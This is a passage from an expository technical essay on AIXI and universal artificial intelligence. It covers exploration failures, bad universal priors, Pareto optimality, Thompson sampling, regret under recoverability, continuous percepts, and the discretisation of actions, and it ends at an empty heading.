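The agent could switch to the better action in any cycle, so it isn't trapped. It doesn't switch because, according to its beliefs, the expected benefit of trying that action again is less than the expected loss of reward. Exploring only when the information seems worth the lost reward is therefore not always enough to find the best policy.

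AIXI's predictions still converge for the actions it takes. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on this property for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. The predictions converge without assuming ergodicity or stationarity, as long as the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. In settings with several agents, they prove that behaviour converges to a state in which each agent's policy is approximately best according to its own beliefs. This is a weaker guarantee than being best in the true environment, since AIXI's refusal to explore in Orseau's example is also best according to AIXI's beliefs.

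### Bad universal priors

AIXI's beliefs depend on its universal prior, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for pure prediction. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, so for a deterministic, computable sequence, it also changes the bound on prediction errors by at most a constant. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

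Their "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$ the designer chooses, such as always going left. For each environment $\nu$, they construct a copy that behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Let $\rho$ be the mixture of these copies and $\xi$ the ordinary universal prior. The new prior is

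$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most 1 under $\xi$ and exactly 0 under $\rho$, so under $\xi'$ it is worth at most $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,000, going left earns 0.01 per cycle, and going right would earn 1. The agent goes left to avoid hell, as long as it expects left to keep earning more than 0.001. Experience can't correct this, because each environment and its copy give identical predictions until the agent goes right, so the relative weights of $\xi$ and $\rho$ stay the same however long it goes left.

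Allowing only machines that can simulate a standard machine with a short translation program would not rule out the dogmatic prior. Leike calculates that the machine behind this prior needs only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, rounded up, which is 10 bits for $\varepsilon=1/1{,}000$. The standard machine can also simulate the dogmatic one with a short program if $\pi$ is simple. And the restriction still leaves open which machine to choose as the standard.

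In another construction, the indifference prior, the machine first reads a string of random bits and uses them to flip the agent's actions before passing them to the environment. The environment is then equally likely to receive either of the two possible actions, whichever one the agent chose. All policies therefore have the same expected reward up to a chosen horizon, and the agent's choice between them depends only on how it breaks ties. A third prior affects AIXI$tl$, Hutter's version with limited computing time. AIXI$tl$ runs a program only if it can prove that the program's estimates of its own value are sound. Leike constructs a machine for which AIXI$tl$ can't prove this about any program, so AIXI$tl$ never acts.

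These results rule out many guarantees one might expect of AIXI regardless of the machine. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on one arm of a bandit forever if that arm gives some reward. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than random guessing. With a horizon of one cycle, AIXI does learn to predict, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect an agent that considers only the next reward.

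Orseau's result holds for every universal prior, but it only shows that AIXI fails in some environments. The dogmatic prior makes AIXI fail in very ordinary environments, but Leike and Hutter designed it to do so. They don't show that a machine chosen without this aim would behave as badly. Leike regards machines designed to make AIXI fail as unnatural, but nobody had yet found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

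### What remains of Pareto optimality

Hutter originally defended AIXI on the grounds that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's 2002 paper proves this by contradiction: such a policy would have a higher weighted sum of values than AIXI, but AIXI maximises that sum. The proof works for any positive weights, including those of the dogmatic prior, so an AIXI that always goes left because this prior makes it expect harm otherwise is also Pareto optimal.

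Leike proves that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose policy B does better than policy A in some environment. Then they must take different actions after some history. Leike constructs an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for A's action and 0 forever for any other. B does worse than A there, so B doesn't beat A across the whole class. Since this works for any A, even an agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal.

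The proof relies on traps, where a single action fixes all later rewards, as in the heaven-and-hell example. Hutter described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and Leike's theorem doesn't contradict that. But every policy satisfies this condition, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

Hutter also proved that AIXI has a stricter property, balanced Pareto optimality, which compares policies by their gains and losses over all environments, weighted by the prior. Leike shows that this is the same as scoring highest on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which adds up a policy's values using the same weights. AIXI gets the top score when the weights come from its own prior. Under a different universal prior, the same AIXI can score close to zero, and any computable policy scores close to the maximum under some prior. Leike concludes that AIXI is a theory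 of intelligence relative to a prior.

### Adding exploration

An agent can be asymptotically optimal if it keeps exploring. Leike argues that it must explore infinitely often, because the environment may change after any finite number of explorations, and for a full effective horizon each time, because a shorter period could miss a delayed reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent normally acts like a Bayesian agent, but starts a period of exploration whenever it expects to learn enough from it. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

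Thompson sampling, a method originally developed for bandits, uses randomness instead. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. If the drawn environment is too optimistic, the rewards are lower than predicted and its weight falls. If it is too pessimistic, the agent may learn nothing from that draw. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent also draws good environments, and following their policies brings rewards that the pessimistic ones didn't predict.

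Leike proves that the expected gap between the optimal value and the value of Thompson sampling goes to zero in every environment of any countable class, whatever the discount. He calls this asymptotic optimality in mean. An agent with this property can still make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as their probability goes to zero. The property neither implies nor follows from weak asymptotic optimality, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as the share of the agent's time they take up goes to zero.

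In Orseau's example, Thompson sampling always assigns some probability to the corridor having just started giving reward, so it keeps trying the corridor. It also overcomes the dogmatic prior, because with $\varepsilon=1/1{,}000$ about one draw in a thousand comes from the original mixture $\xi$, and some of these draws make the agent go right.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it follows the policy for each sampled environment for a full effective horizon, even when its observations already indicate that turning back would be better. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Their proof does not cover randomised policies. Leike expected Thompson sampling to be strongly asymptotically optimal if it sampled a new environment in every cycle, given strong assumptions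 about the discount, but he considered this too inefficient for practical use.

Even in harmless environments, exploration can lose more reward than it gains. In one of Leike's examples, a bandit has one arm known to give a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and $n$ other arms, of which one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. The Bayesian agent keeps pulling the known arm. Thompson sampling always follows the best policy for the environment it has drawn, so it tries about $n/2$ of the other arms before it finds the best. If $n$ is 1,000, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the agent plans 1,000 cycles ahead, the Bayesian agent gives up a total reward of 1, and Thompson sampling gives up about 500.

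### Recovering from mistakes

Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how much reward an agent loses over its life. Regret measures this loss. After $m$ cycles, it is the expected total reward of the best policy for those cycles minus the agent's. If regret grows more slowly than $m$, the average loss per cycle goes to zero. In the heaven-and-hell example, an agent that doesn't randomise has a regret of $m$ in one of the two environments, so no general bound below $m$ is possible.

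Leike therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, while another behaves as badly as possible for $t$ cycles and then switches to the best policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from then on goes to zero as $t$ grows. In such an environment, a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than $m$ if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Under these conditions, Thompson sampling's average loss per cycle goes to zero.

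Whether an environment is recoverable depends partly on the discount. Suppose a robot can always get back from wherever it has ended up, but needs 50 cycles to do it. Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.99, those cycles always carry 39% of the remaining weight, so the robot's environment doesn't count as recoverable. A horizon that grows with age fixes this, but under power-law discounting it grows in proportion to age. That is too fast for the theorem, because an exploration period that lasts a full horizon then takes up a constant fraction of the agent's life so far. Leike suggests weights of $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ as a compromise. Their effective horizon grows with the square root of age, to about 139 cycles in cycle 10,000 and 1,387 in cycle 1,000,000.

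| Discount | Effective horizon | Is the Bayesian agent for a class of ergodic processes asymptotically optimal? | Can a deterministic agent be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments? | Does Leike's regret theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Constant | Not for every prior | Yes | Yes, but few environments are recoverable |
| Power law | Proportional to age | Yes | No | No |
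| $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | Proportional to the square root of age | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of discount therefore affects which guarantees are possible, as well as how far ahead the agent looks. With the quadratic discount that Hutter preferred by 2006, his result for ergodic processes holds, but no deterministic agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

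### The danger of exploration

If an environment contains traps, asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid them. Once the agent is in hell, every action is equally good, so the gap in value is zero. The requirement even pushes the agent towards traps, because it has to try actions that look fatal but might lead to a large reward in some computable environment. Leike sums this up in a sentence he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

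Michael Cohen and Hutter later argued that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will probably be destroyed or disabled wherever that can happen. Even small risks accumulate over repeated tests. If each test carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tests and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If it must keep testing forever at that risk, it will almost certainly be destroyed.

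Hutter replies to the heaven-and-hell example that we shouldn't blame an agent much for a single wrong decision when it had too little information to make the right one. If no policy can solve a task, failing at it is not a defect of AIXI. This is convincing for that example, where the agent had no evidence at all. Orseau's example is harder to excuse because the agent could have gathered the evidence and chose not to. We could still defend its choice to stop looking, given its beliefs and the reward it expected to lose by looking. But we could defend the dogmatic agent in the same way, so we still need to justify an agent's prior even if we judge the agent by what it could have known.

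A designer can also give the agent information before it faces any danger. Hutter remarks that an embodied agent needs innate skills or a guarded childhood, and two of the results above help explain why this would work. Leike points out that a Bayesian agent may not explore enough by itself, but it learns enough from a history in which another policy has explored sufficiently. That policy could belong to a teacher, or to the agent itself in a place where its mistakes do no lasting harm.

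Hutter also notes that in some classes of environments, the best possible bound on the number of errors is about $2^{K(\mu)}$, which is useless for an environment with a complexity of 100 bits. But if the agent's early percepts contain all but 5 bits of the information about $\mu$, a bound of the same form for the remaining cycles is only about $2^5=32$. The information can come in any form, as long as it arrives before the agent has to make a choice it cannot undo.

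## Can a continuous world be learned from finite observations?

AIXI can learn to predict a continuous world if its sensors deliver finitely many bits and a program can calculate the probabilities of those bits. Physical limits on sensors keep the number of bits finite. It is less certain that a program can calculate the probabilities, because the constants of nature might be real numbers whose digits no program can calculate.

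### What a sensor can deliver

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage that varies continuously, but it responds only to a limited range of frequencies, called its bandwidth, and it adds some noise. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the greatest number of bits per second that such a signal can carry reliably:

$$C=B\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right),$$

in which $S/N$ is the ratio of the signal's average power to the noise's, and the bandwidth $B$ is in hertz. With a bandwidth of 4,000 hertz and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, the limit is $4{,}000\times\log_2 101$, or about 26,600 bits per second. That is less than the 65,536 bits that Hutter imagined for the action and percept of a single cycle.

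A rough calculation shows where this number comes from. A signal with a bandwidth of 4,000 hertz has only 8,000 independent values per second, which determine all the values in between. Noise leaves only about $\sqrt{1+S/N}\approx 10$ distinguishable levels for each value, or 3.3 bits. The theorem assumes noise with a bell-shaped distribution and equal strength at all frequencies, so a real microphone will have a somewhat different limit. MathWorld's *Shannon-Hartley Theorem* notes that $C$ is an upper bound that a particular code may not reach, but this argument needs only an upper bound.

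The argument depends on the noise, because a perfectly noiseless voltage could carry unlimited information in the digits of a single value. In a noisy voltage, the digits after the first few depend almost entirely on the noise, so rounding the voltage to a grid much finer than the noise discards almost nothing about the sound.

### From a continuous world to a distribution over readings

Once the readings are rounded, the world gives a probability to every finite sequence of them. Suppose the world starts in a random state, follows some law that takes the agent's actions into account, and reaches the agent through a noisy sensor. Then

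$$\mu(x_1\ldots x_n\mid a_1\ldots a_n)=\Pr\{\text{starting states and noise that lead to } x_1\ldots x_n \text{ under } a_1\ldots a_n\}.$$

AIXI has to learn only the left-hand side, which contains only finite strings, even though the right-hand side ranges over a continuum of states.

As in the thermostat example, a program that can calculate the law, the noise and the distribution of starting states can normally calculate $\mu$ too. However, a program can't always tell whether a value lies exactly on the boundary between two readings, since further digits might put it on either side. Smooth noise removes this difficulty because values very close to a boundary then have a very small probability, which the program can make as small as it likes by calculating more digits.

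Solomonoff's bound, introduced earlier for bits, then applies to whole readings. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, proves for any finite set of percepts that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\sum_{x}\big(\xi(x\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the percepts before cycle $t$ and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average under $\mu$. This needed a proof of its own. An agent that receives a whole image per cycle has to predict all the bits of the image before it sees any of them, whereas in the binary version it sees each bit before it predicts the next.

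If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 693. Each cycle in which $\xi$'s probability for some percept differs from $\mu$'s by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such cycles is at most 69,300. That is 0.4% of the 17 million cycles in Hutter's typical history. For an agent that acts, the bound covers only the consequences of the actions it takes.

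The bound is an average over all sequences that $\mu$ could produce. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, discusses a universal prior that predicts badly on one sequence, even though that sequence passes every computable test of randomness. Such sequences have total probability zero, so this matters little in practice. Milovanov also describes a predictor that avoids this failure by using whichever computable distribution best explains the data so far.

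### Rounding and the Markov property

Rounding does have a side effect that would trouble many other learning algorithms. Imagine an object that moves 0.4 metres to the right in every cycle. Its exact position has the Markov property, because the next position is always the present one plus 0.4. Now let the sensor round the position down to a whole metre. If the object starts at 0.1 metres, the readings are

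$$0,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,1,\,2,\,2,\,2,\,3,\,3,\,4,\ldots$$

The first 1 is followed by another 1, but the second is followed by a 2. The latest reading therefore no longer determines the next one, and the sequence of readings is no longer Markov. To an agent that looked only at the latest reading, the object would seem to move at random. The agent's best guess would be that the reading stays the same, and it would be wrong in 40% of cycles forever.

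The earlier readings supply information missing from the latest one. If the agent knows the speed, it can work out from the first five readings that the object started somewhere between 0 and 0.2 metres. It can then predict every later reading without ever learning the exact position. At other speeds, no fixed number of past readings is enough. If the object moves $\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$ metres per cycle, then however many recent readings the agent keeps, some sequences of them are consistent with more than one next reading.

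As with the cup in the cupboard, AIXI's use of the whole history solves the problem. For any distribution at all, we can write

$$\mu(x_1\ldots x_n)=\mu(x_1)\,\mu(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots\mu(x_n\mid x_1\ldots x_{n-1}),$$

and the bound above compares $\xi$ with these factors one by one. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, accordingly states his prediction bounds without assuming the Markov property. A designer who rounds AIXI's percepts has no need to look for a grid that preserves the Markov property.

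### A coin of uncomputable bias

The law of the world could contain a constant that no program can compute. Almost all real numbers are like this, because there are only countably many programs. The simplest case is a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, where each binary digit of $\theta$ was set by a fair coin toss. No program can compute the distribution of tosses, so it lies outside AIXI's class, and the bound $K(\mu)\ln2$ is infinite.

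AIXI can still predict the coin, because its class contains coins that are almost the same. Hutter shows that if a nearby distribution $\hat\mu$ belongs to the class, the accumulated error is at most the description length of $\hat\mu$ plus the divergence between $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$. The divergence is the average logarithm of the whole sequence's probability under $\mu$ divided by its probability under $\hat\mu$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A divergence of 2 nats means that the sequence is typically about $e^2\approx7$ times as probable under $\mu$ as under $\hat\mu$.

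Cutting $\theta$ off after ten binary digits gives an error $\delta$ of less than $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. For a bias near 1/2, each toss adds about $2\delta^2$ nats to the divergence, so a million tosses add at most about 1.9 nats. Even with all million tosses, a statistician could hardly tell the truncated bias from the true one, because an estimate from that many tosses typically has an error of 0.0005.

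Ten bits don't suffice forever, but the agent can bring in longer approximations as the tosses accumulate. With $\ell$ digits, the total cost after $n$ tosses is roughly

$$\ell\ln2+2n\,4^{-\ell},$$

plus a small amount for the rest of the program. Additional digits make the first term larger and the second smaller. The best compromise is $\ell\approx\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$, for which the cost is $\tfrac12\ln n$ plus about 1.2 nats.

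| Tosses | Largest divergence with ten digits (nats) | Best number of digits | Total cost with that number (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 1 million | 1.9 | 11 | 8.1 |
| 1 billion | 1,900 | 16 | 11.6 |
| 1 trillion | 1.9 million | 21 | 15.0 |

For a computable bias such as 1/3, the total error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many tosses there are. For an uncomputable bias, the total grows without limit, but each thousandfold increase in the number of tosses adds only about 3.5 nats, so the average error per toss still goes to zero.

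Hutter reaches the same conclusion without needing a separate approximation for each $n$. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, which follows from treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A very short program can calculate this estimate, so the universal prior includes Laplace's rule among its hypotheses. The universal predictor's accumulated error on a coin of any bias, computable or not, therefore exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses the same example to argue that a continuous range of hypotheses gives no advantage over the universal prior.

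The argument extends to laws with several unknown constants. With $d$ constants, and probabilities that depend on them smoothly enough, the total extra log loss grows as $\tfrac d2\ln n$. For 20 constants and the lifetime Hutter uses, $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) cycles, the total is about 220 nats. More generally, the universal predictor's average error per cycle goes to zero whenever that of some computable predictor does. In a world that introduced a new uncomputable constant in every cycle, its average error might not go to zero, but then no computable predictor's would either. Laws that are themselves uncomputable, rather than just containing uncomputable constants, raise a separate question.

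An agent often needs to know much less than the exact bias of a coin. To guess the next toss, it can name whichever side has come up more often so far. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) proves that, for computable biases, this rule reaches the lowest possible long-run error rate, which is 30% for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The law of large numbers gives the same result for uncomputable biases. Bets at fixed odds require a more precise estimate of the bias, but small errors cause only small losses. If a bet costs 0.7 and pays 1 on heads, an agent that wrongly declines it at a bias of 0.7004 loses an average of 0.0004 per toss.

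Giving AIXI a continuous prior over all biases would make some of its predictions worse. Hutter illustrates this with ravens. After 1,000 black ravens, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,001/1,002 that the next one is black, but only 1,001/2,001, about one half, that the next 1,000 all are. The probability that all future ravens are black stays at zero, because a continuous prior gives no weight to any single bias, including a bias of exactly 1. The universal prior gives positive weight to every computable bias, so under it, enough observations of black ravens can make it highly probable that all ravens are black.

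### Percepts that are real numbers

So far the percepts have been rounded, even where the world behind them was continuous. If a percept were an exact real number, each possible value would usually have probability zero, and AIXI would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the probability of the next percept.

Statisticians handle this with densities. A density $p(x)$ is the probability of a narrow interval around $x$, divided by the interval's width. Suppose a thermometer's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, centred on 20 degrees under one hypothesis and 21 under another. A reading of exactly 20.3 has a density 1.22 times as high under the first hypothesis, so the agent multiplies the odds in favour of that hypothesis by 1.22. If the thermometer rounds to the nearest tenth, the probability of each reading is its density times about 0.1 under both hypotheses,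 and the ratio remains 1.22. For a sensor this noisy, rounding hardly affects what the agent learns.

Densities do change how we have to measure error. If we convert the readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the predictions stay the same, but every density shrinks by a factor of 1.8, and so does the total squared gap between two densities. The total absolute gap doesn't change. Hutter mentions this advantage of the absolute gap for continuous percepts, but his theorems don't cover them.

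Mathematicians have extended much of the underlying theory to computable metric spaces. Such a space has a distance between any two points and a numbered list of special points that come arbitrarily close to all the others. A program can calculate the distance between any two special points. *Ornstein Isomorphism and Algorithmic Randomness* (2014) gives the unit interval as an example, where the fractions can serve as the special points. A probability measure on the space is computable if a program can calculate the probability of any finite collection of balls around special points.

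*Computability of probability measures and Martin-Löf randomness over metric spaces* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2007) shows that any such space with a computable measure is equivalent to the space of infinite bit sequences, apart from a set of points with probability zero. For the unit interval with equal probability everywhere, the translation is the binary expansion. The exceptions are fractions such as 1/2, which has two expansions, 0.1000… and 0.0111…. A real-valued percept is therefore much like an infinite sequence of bits. But the theorem assumes the measure is already given, while AIXI has to learn it.

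The theory also includes universal tests of randomness. A test for a measure gives every outcome a score that a program can approximate from below, and the average score under the measure is at most 1. A score of 1,000 or more is evidence against the measure, because under that measure it has a probability of at most 1/1,000. A universal test scores every outcome at least as high as any other test, up to a constant factor. In *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, Gács proved that a single test is universal for all measures at once, provided the space meets a technical condition. Hoyrup and Rojas removed the condition, and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states the theorem without it. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) adds that several standard notions of randomness carry over to these spaces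 with minor changes.

A test scores outcomes against a given measure, so it isn't a predictor, but it leads to a continuous counterpart of the universal prior. Under the uniform measure on the unit interval, a test has an average of at most 1. This makes it a probability density, except that the area under its graph may be less than 1. The universal test is at least a constant fraction of every other such density that a program can approximate from below, just as $\xi$ is at least a constant fraction of every distribution in its class.

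This density leaves out hypotheses that predict one exact value, since they have no density, and it is infinite at every computable number. For example, short programs can describe ever narrower spikes around 1/2, and the spikes' heights grow much faster than their weights shrink. After a reading of exactly 1/2, the agent would have to divide infinity by infinity. A noisy sensor has zero probability of producing such a reading, but in a noiseless world that ran on a deterministic program, every reading would be a computable number and the method would fail immediately. Rounding the percepts avoids these problems, and if the rounding is sufficiently fine, a sensor of finite capacity loses almost nothing.

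### How much the coding matters

The designer still has to choose a grid and a way of writing the readings as symbols. For some priors, this choice greatly affects the agent's predictions. A generalised form of Laplace's rule gives a reading that has occurred $h$ times in $n$ cycles a probability of $(h+1)/(n+N)$, where $N$ is the number of possible readings. With ten possible readings, an agent that has seen the same reading 100 times in a row gives it a 92% probability of occurring next. If the designer divides the same range into 1,000 possible readings, that probability is only 9%.

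The universal prior is much less sensitive, because a short program can repeat a reading however fine the grid is. Hutter shows that if a program $f$ translates one code into another, the complexity of an object rises by at most $K(f)$, up to a constant that depends on the machine. The same holds in the other direction if the translation is reversible. A change of code that takes 20 bits to describe therefore changes the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of up to about a million, but adds only $20\ln2\approx14$ to the bound on total error. This is negligible over 17 million cycles, but an agent that runs for only 20 cycles might make those errors in most of them.

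Some codes take far more bits to describe. If somebody wires the 65,536 pixels of a camera in random order, describing the wiring takes about 954,000 bits, which adds about 660,000 to the bound. If the camera delivers one image per second, an agent that runs for an hour receives only 3,600 images, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

The agent may do much better than the bound, since a single image can carry thousands of bits about the wiring. In Hutter's example, an agent repeatedly sees the same image, which has a complexity of a million bits. The bound on total error allows hundreds of thousands of mistakes, but a sharper bound limits the errors after the first image to a small constant. Hutter still accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for histories shorter than the program that translates between two universal machines. His remedy, as with traps, is to give the agent background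 knowledge at the start.

### What rounding loses for good

A long history can make up for a coarse sensor in the case of the moving object, but not in a chaotic system, where small differences grow exponentially. A standard example is a number $x$ between 0 and 1 that doubles in every cycle and loses its whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary, each cycle shifts the digits one place to the left and drops the first one.

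Suppose the sensor reports the first ten binary digits of $x$. The next reading will contain nine digits that the agent has already seen and one new digit. The reading ten cycles ahead will contain only new digits. If the starting point was random, these are as unpredictable as tosses of a fair coin. A sensor with 20 digits is about a thousand times as precise, but extends the forecast by only ten cycles.

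Remembering the whole history doesn't help. After 100 cycles the agent knows the first 110 digits of the starting point, but still only ten digits of the present value. These readings narrow down only the past, whereas the readings of the steadily moving object also narrowed down where it was going.

AIXI easily learns the distribution of these readings, because each new digit is a fair coin toss, which a very short program can describe. Its predictions will soon be about as good as any agent's could be with the same sensor. But an agent with a better sensor could get more reward. If the reward depends on betting correctly on the first digit of $x$ 20 cycles from now, an agent with a 30-digit sensor always wins, while AIXI with its ten digits wins half the time. More computing time or a better prior wouldn't change this, since the missing digits were never in AIXI's percepts. AIXI is optimal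 only relative to the percepts it gets, and the designer sets this limit by choosing the grid.

AIXI does better if the starting point is computable. From 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, the new digits alternate between 0 and 1, and AIXI soon predicts all of them. If the starting point is a typical uncomputable number, every cycle brings one more digit that no program could have predicted, which adds $\ln2$ nats of log loss. Over a million cycles the loss is about 693,000 nats, compared with about 8 for the coin of uncomputable bias. The loss is so much larger because every digit of the chaotic system's starting point eventually decides a reading, while changing a distant digit of $\theta$ hardly changes the coin's probabilities. Uncomputable constants are therefore harmless to AIXI only if the readings depend on them smoothly.

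An agent that can influence the system may not need long forecasts. Suppose it can shift $x$ by any amount after each doubling. It knows the current value to within 1/1,024, so it knows the doubled value to within 1/512 and can move it to within 1/512 of a target. The next reading restores the original precision, so the agent can keep $x$ near the target forever.

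## Can a continuous range of actions be cut down to a finite list?

A finite list can replace a continuous range of actions if similar actions have similar consequences. The list then contains an action almost as good as the best one, and trying one action also gives the agent information about neighbouring actions. AIXI doesn't assume that similar actions have similar consequences, and in some computable environments they don't.

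Actions are harder to discretize than percepts for two reasons. First, AIXI averages over percepts but must pick a single action, and an infinite set of actions may have no best member. Second, a camera delivers all its pixels at once, but the agent observes the consequences of only one action per cycle, so it needs 65,536 cycles to try each of 65,536 possible actions once.

AIXI's predictions converge only for the actions it takes. It also needs accurate predictions for the alternatives if it is to choose as well as an agent that knows the environment. Hutter calls an environment uniform if the prediction error for every other action is at most a constant times the error for the action taken, and he concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform.

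### When a best action exists

If the action can be any number below 1 and the reward equals the action, there is no best action, because a number closer to 1 always gives a higher reward. Adding 1 to the range makes 1 the best action, unless the reward drops there, as with a motor that runs faster at higher settings but burns out at exactly 1.

A best action exists if the value is a continuous function of the action and the set of actions is compact, which for a range of numbers means closed and bounded. Some sequence of actions has values that approach the least upper bound. Because the set is compact, a subsequence converges to an action in the set, and that action's value equals the bound because the value is continuous.

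For an agent that plans ahead, the value of an action includes later rewards, so those rewards must also vary continuously with the action. If there are finitely many percepts and the horizon is finite, it is enough for each percept's probability to vary continuously with all the actions so far. The value in the last cycle is then continuous, and so is its maximum over the last action, so expectimax can work backwards as before.

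In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter use the same two conditions to deal with an infinite future. Their agent has finitely many actions and percepts, which makes the set of infinite histories compact. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous over these histories. Continuity limits how much the distant future can matter, but it doesn't require two similar actions in the same cycle to have similar values.

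Their setting has something in common with real-valued actions, because a real number written in binary is also an infinite sequence. An environment program that reads the action digit by digit has to print its percept after finitely many digits, since it can never read them all. If it does so for every action, compactness implies that some fixed number of digits, $n$, is enough for all of them, so a list of $2^n$ actions loses nothing. However, $n$ has no upper limit across all programs.

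AIXI's class also includes programs that never respond to some actions, and for these programs there may be no best action. For example, a program could search the action's digits for the first 1 and give a reward of $1-1/n$ if that 1 is in position $n$. The action 0.0001 then earns more than 0.001, but an action of all zeros keeps the program searching forever.

The lack of a best action is a small problem in itself. If rewards are bounded, the agent can always find an action whose value is as close to the least upper bound as it chooses. An agent that accepts a shortfall of 0.001 in the first cycle, and half as much in each cycle after that, loses less than 0.002 in total.

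### What a grid costs

Suppose the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of action. This is called a Lipschitz condition. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal pieces and keep only the midpoint of each. Every action is then within $1/(2N)$ of a midpoint, so in a single decision the best action on the list earns at most

$$\frac{L}{2N}$$

less than the best action overall. With $L=1$ and 100 actions, the loss is at most 0.005. It reaches this limit if the reward has a sharp peak halfway between two actions on the list. A rounded peak costs much less. If the reward is $1-(a-a^*)^2$, where $a^*$ is the best action, the loss is at most $1/(4N^2)$, or 0.000025.

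If each action affects only the reward in its own cycle, the loss over $m$ cycles is at most $mL/(2N)$, an average of at most $L/(2N)$ per cycle. But actions usually affect later rewards too, so $L$ has to bound the change in present and future reward together, which can be much larger. If rounding each decision reduces this combined reward by at most $\varepsilon$, the total loss under geometric discounting is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,\varepsilon$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

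In a system that doubles every deviation, an uncorrected error of 0.005 exceeds 1 after eight cycles. An agent that observes the deviation can offset most of it with its next action, like the agent that kept a chaotic number near a target, so the errors don't have to accumulate. The worst case is a sudden jump in value. If a tiny change in steering decides whether a robot falls into a shaft, no finite $L$ applies. If the grid contains no safe steering angle, the robot loses all its later reward.

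The number of actions also grows quickly with the number of things to control. A robot arm with seven joints and ten levels for each has $10^7$ actions. If $L=1$ and we measure the distance between two actions by the joint where they differ most, this grid loses up to 0.05 per decision. Reducing the loss to 0.005 takes 100 levels per joint, or $10^{14}$ actions. AIXI's definition ignores computing time, so it allows a maximum over $10^{14}$ actions, but the agent still has to learn which one is best.

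### When only one action works

In Hutter's OnlyOne example, only one of $N$ actions is rewarded, so any agent may fail $N-1$ times before it succeeds. An agent with 8-bit control has 256 actions and may fail 255 times. With 16-bit control it has 65,536 actions and may fail 65,535 times, about 256 times as many.

The finer control adds only about eight bits to the complexity of the environment $\mu$. In a prediction problem, these would add $8\ln2\approx5.5$ to the bound on total error. In OnlyOne, the number of failures grows in proportion to $2^{K(\mu)}$, because a reward of 0 rules out just one action, whereas a sequence predictor sees the correct answer after each guess.

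With a smooth reward, a single try can rule out many actions. If $L=1$ and an action earns 0.2, no action within 0.3 of it can earn more than 0.5. Smoothness makes the search manageable, while a finite number of actions only ensures that it ends eventually. AIXI's definition includes no distance between actions, so turns of 30.0 and 30.1 degrees are just two different strings, and the agent has to learn that they do nearly the same thing.

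### Does the universal prior favour smooth rewards?

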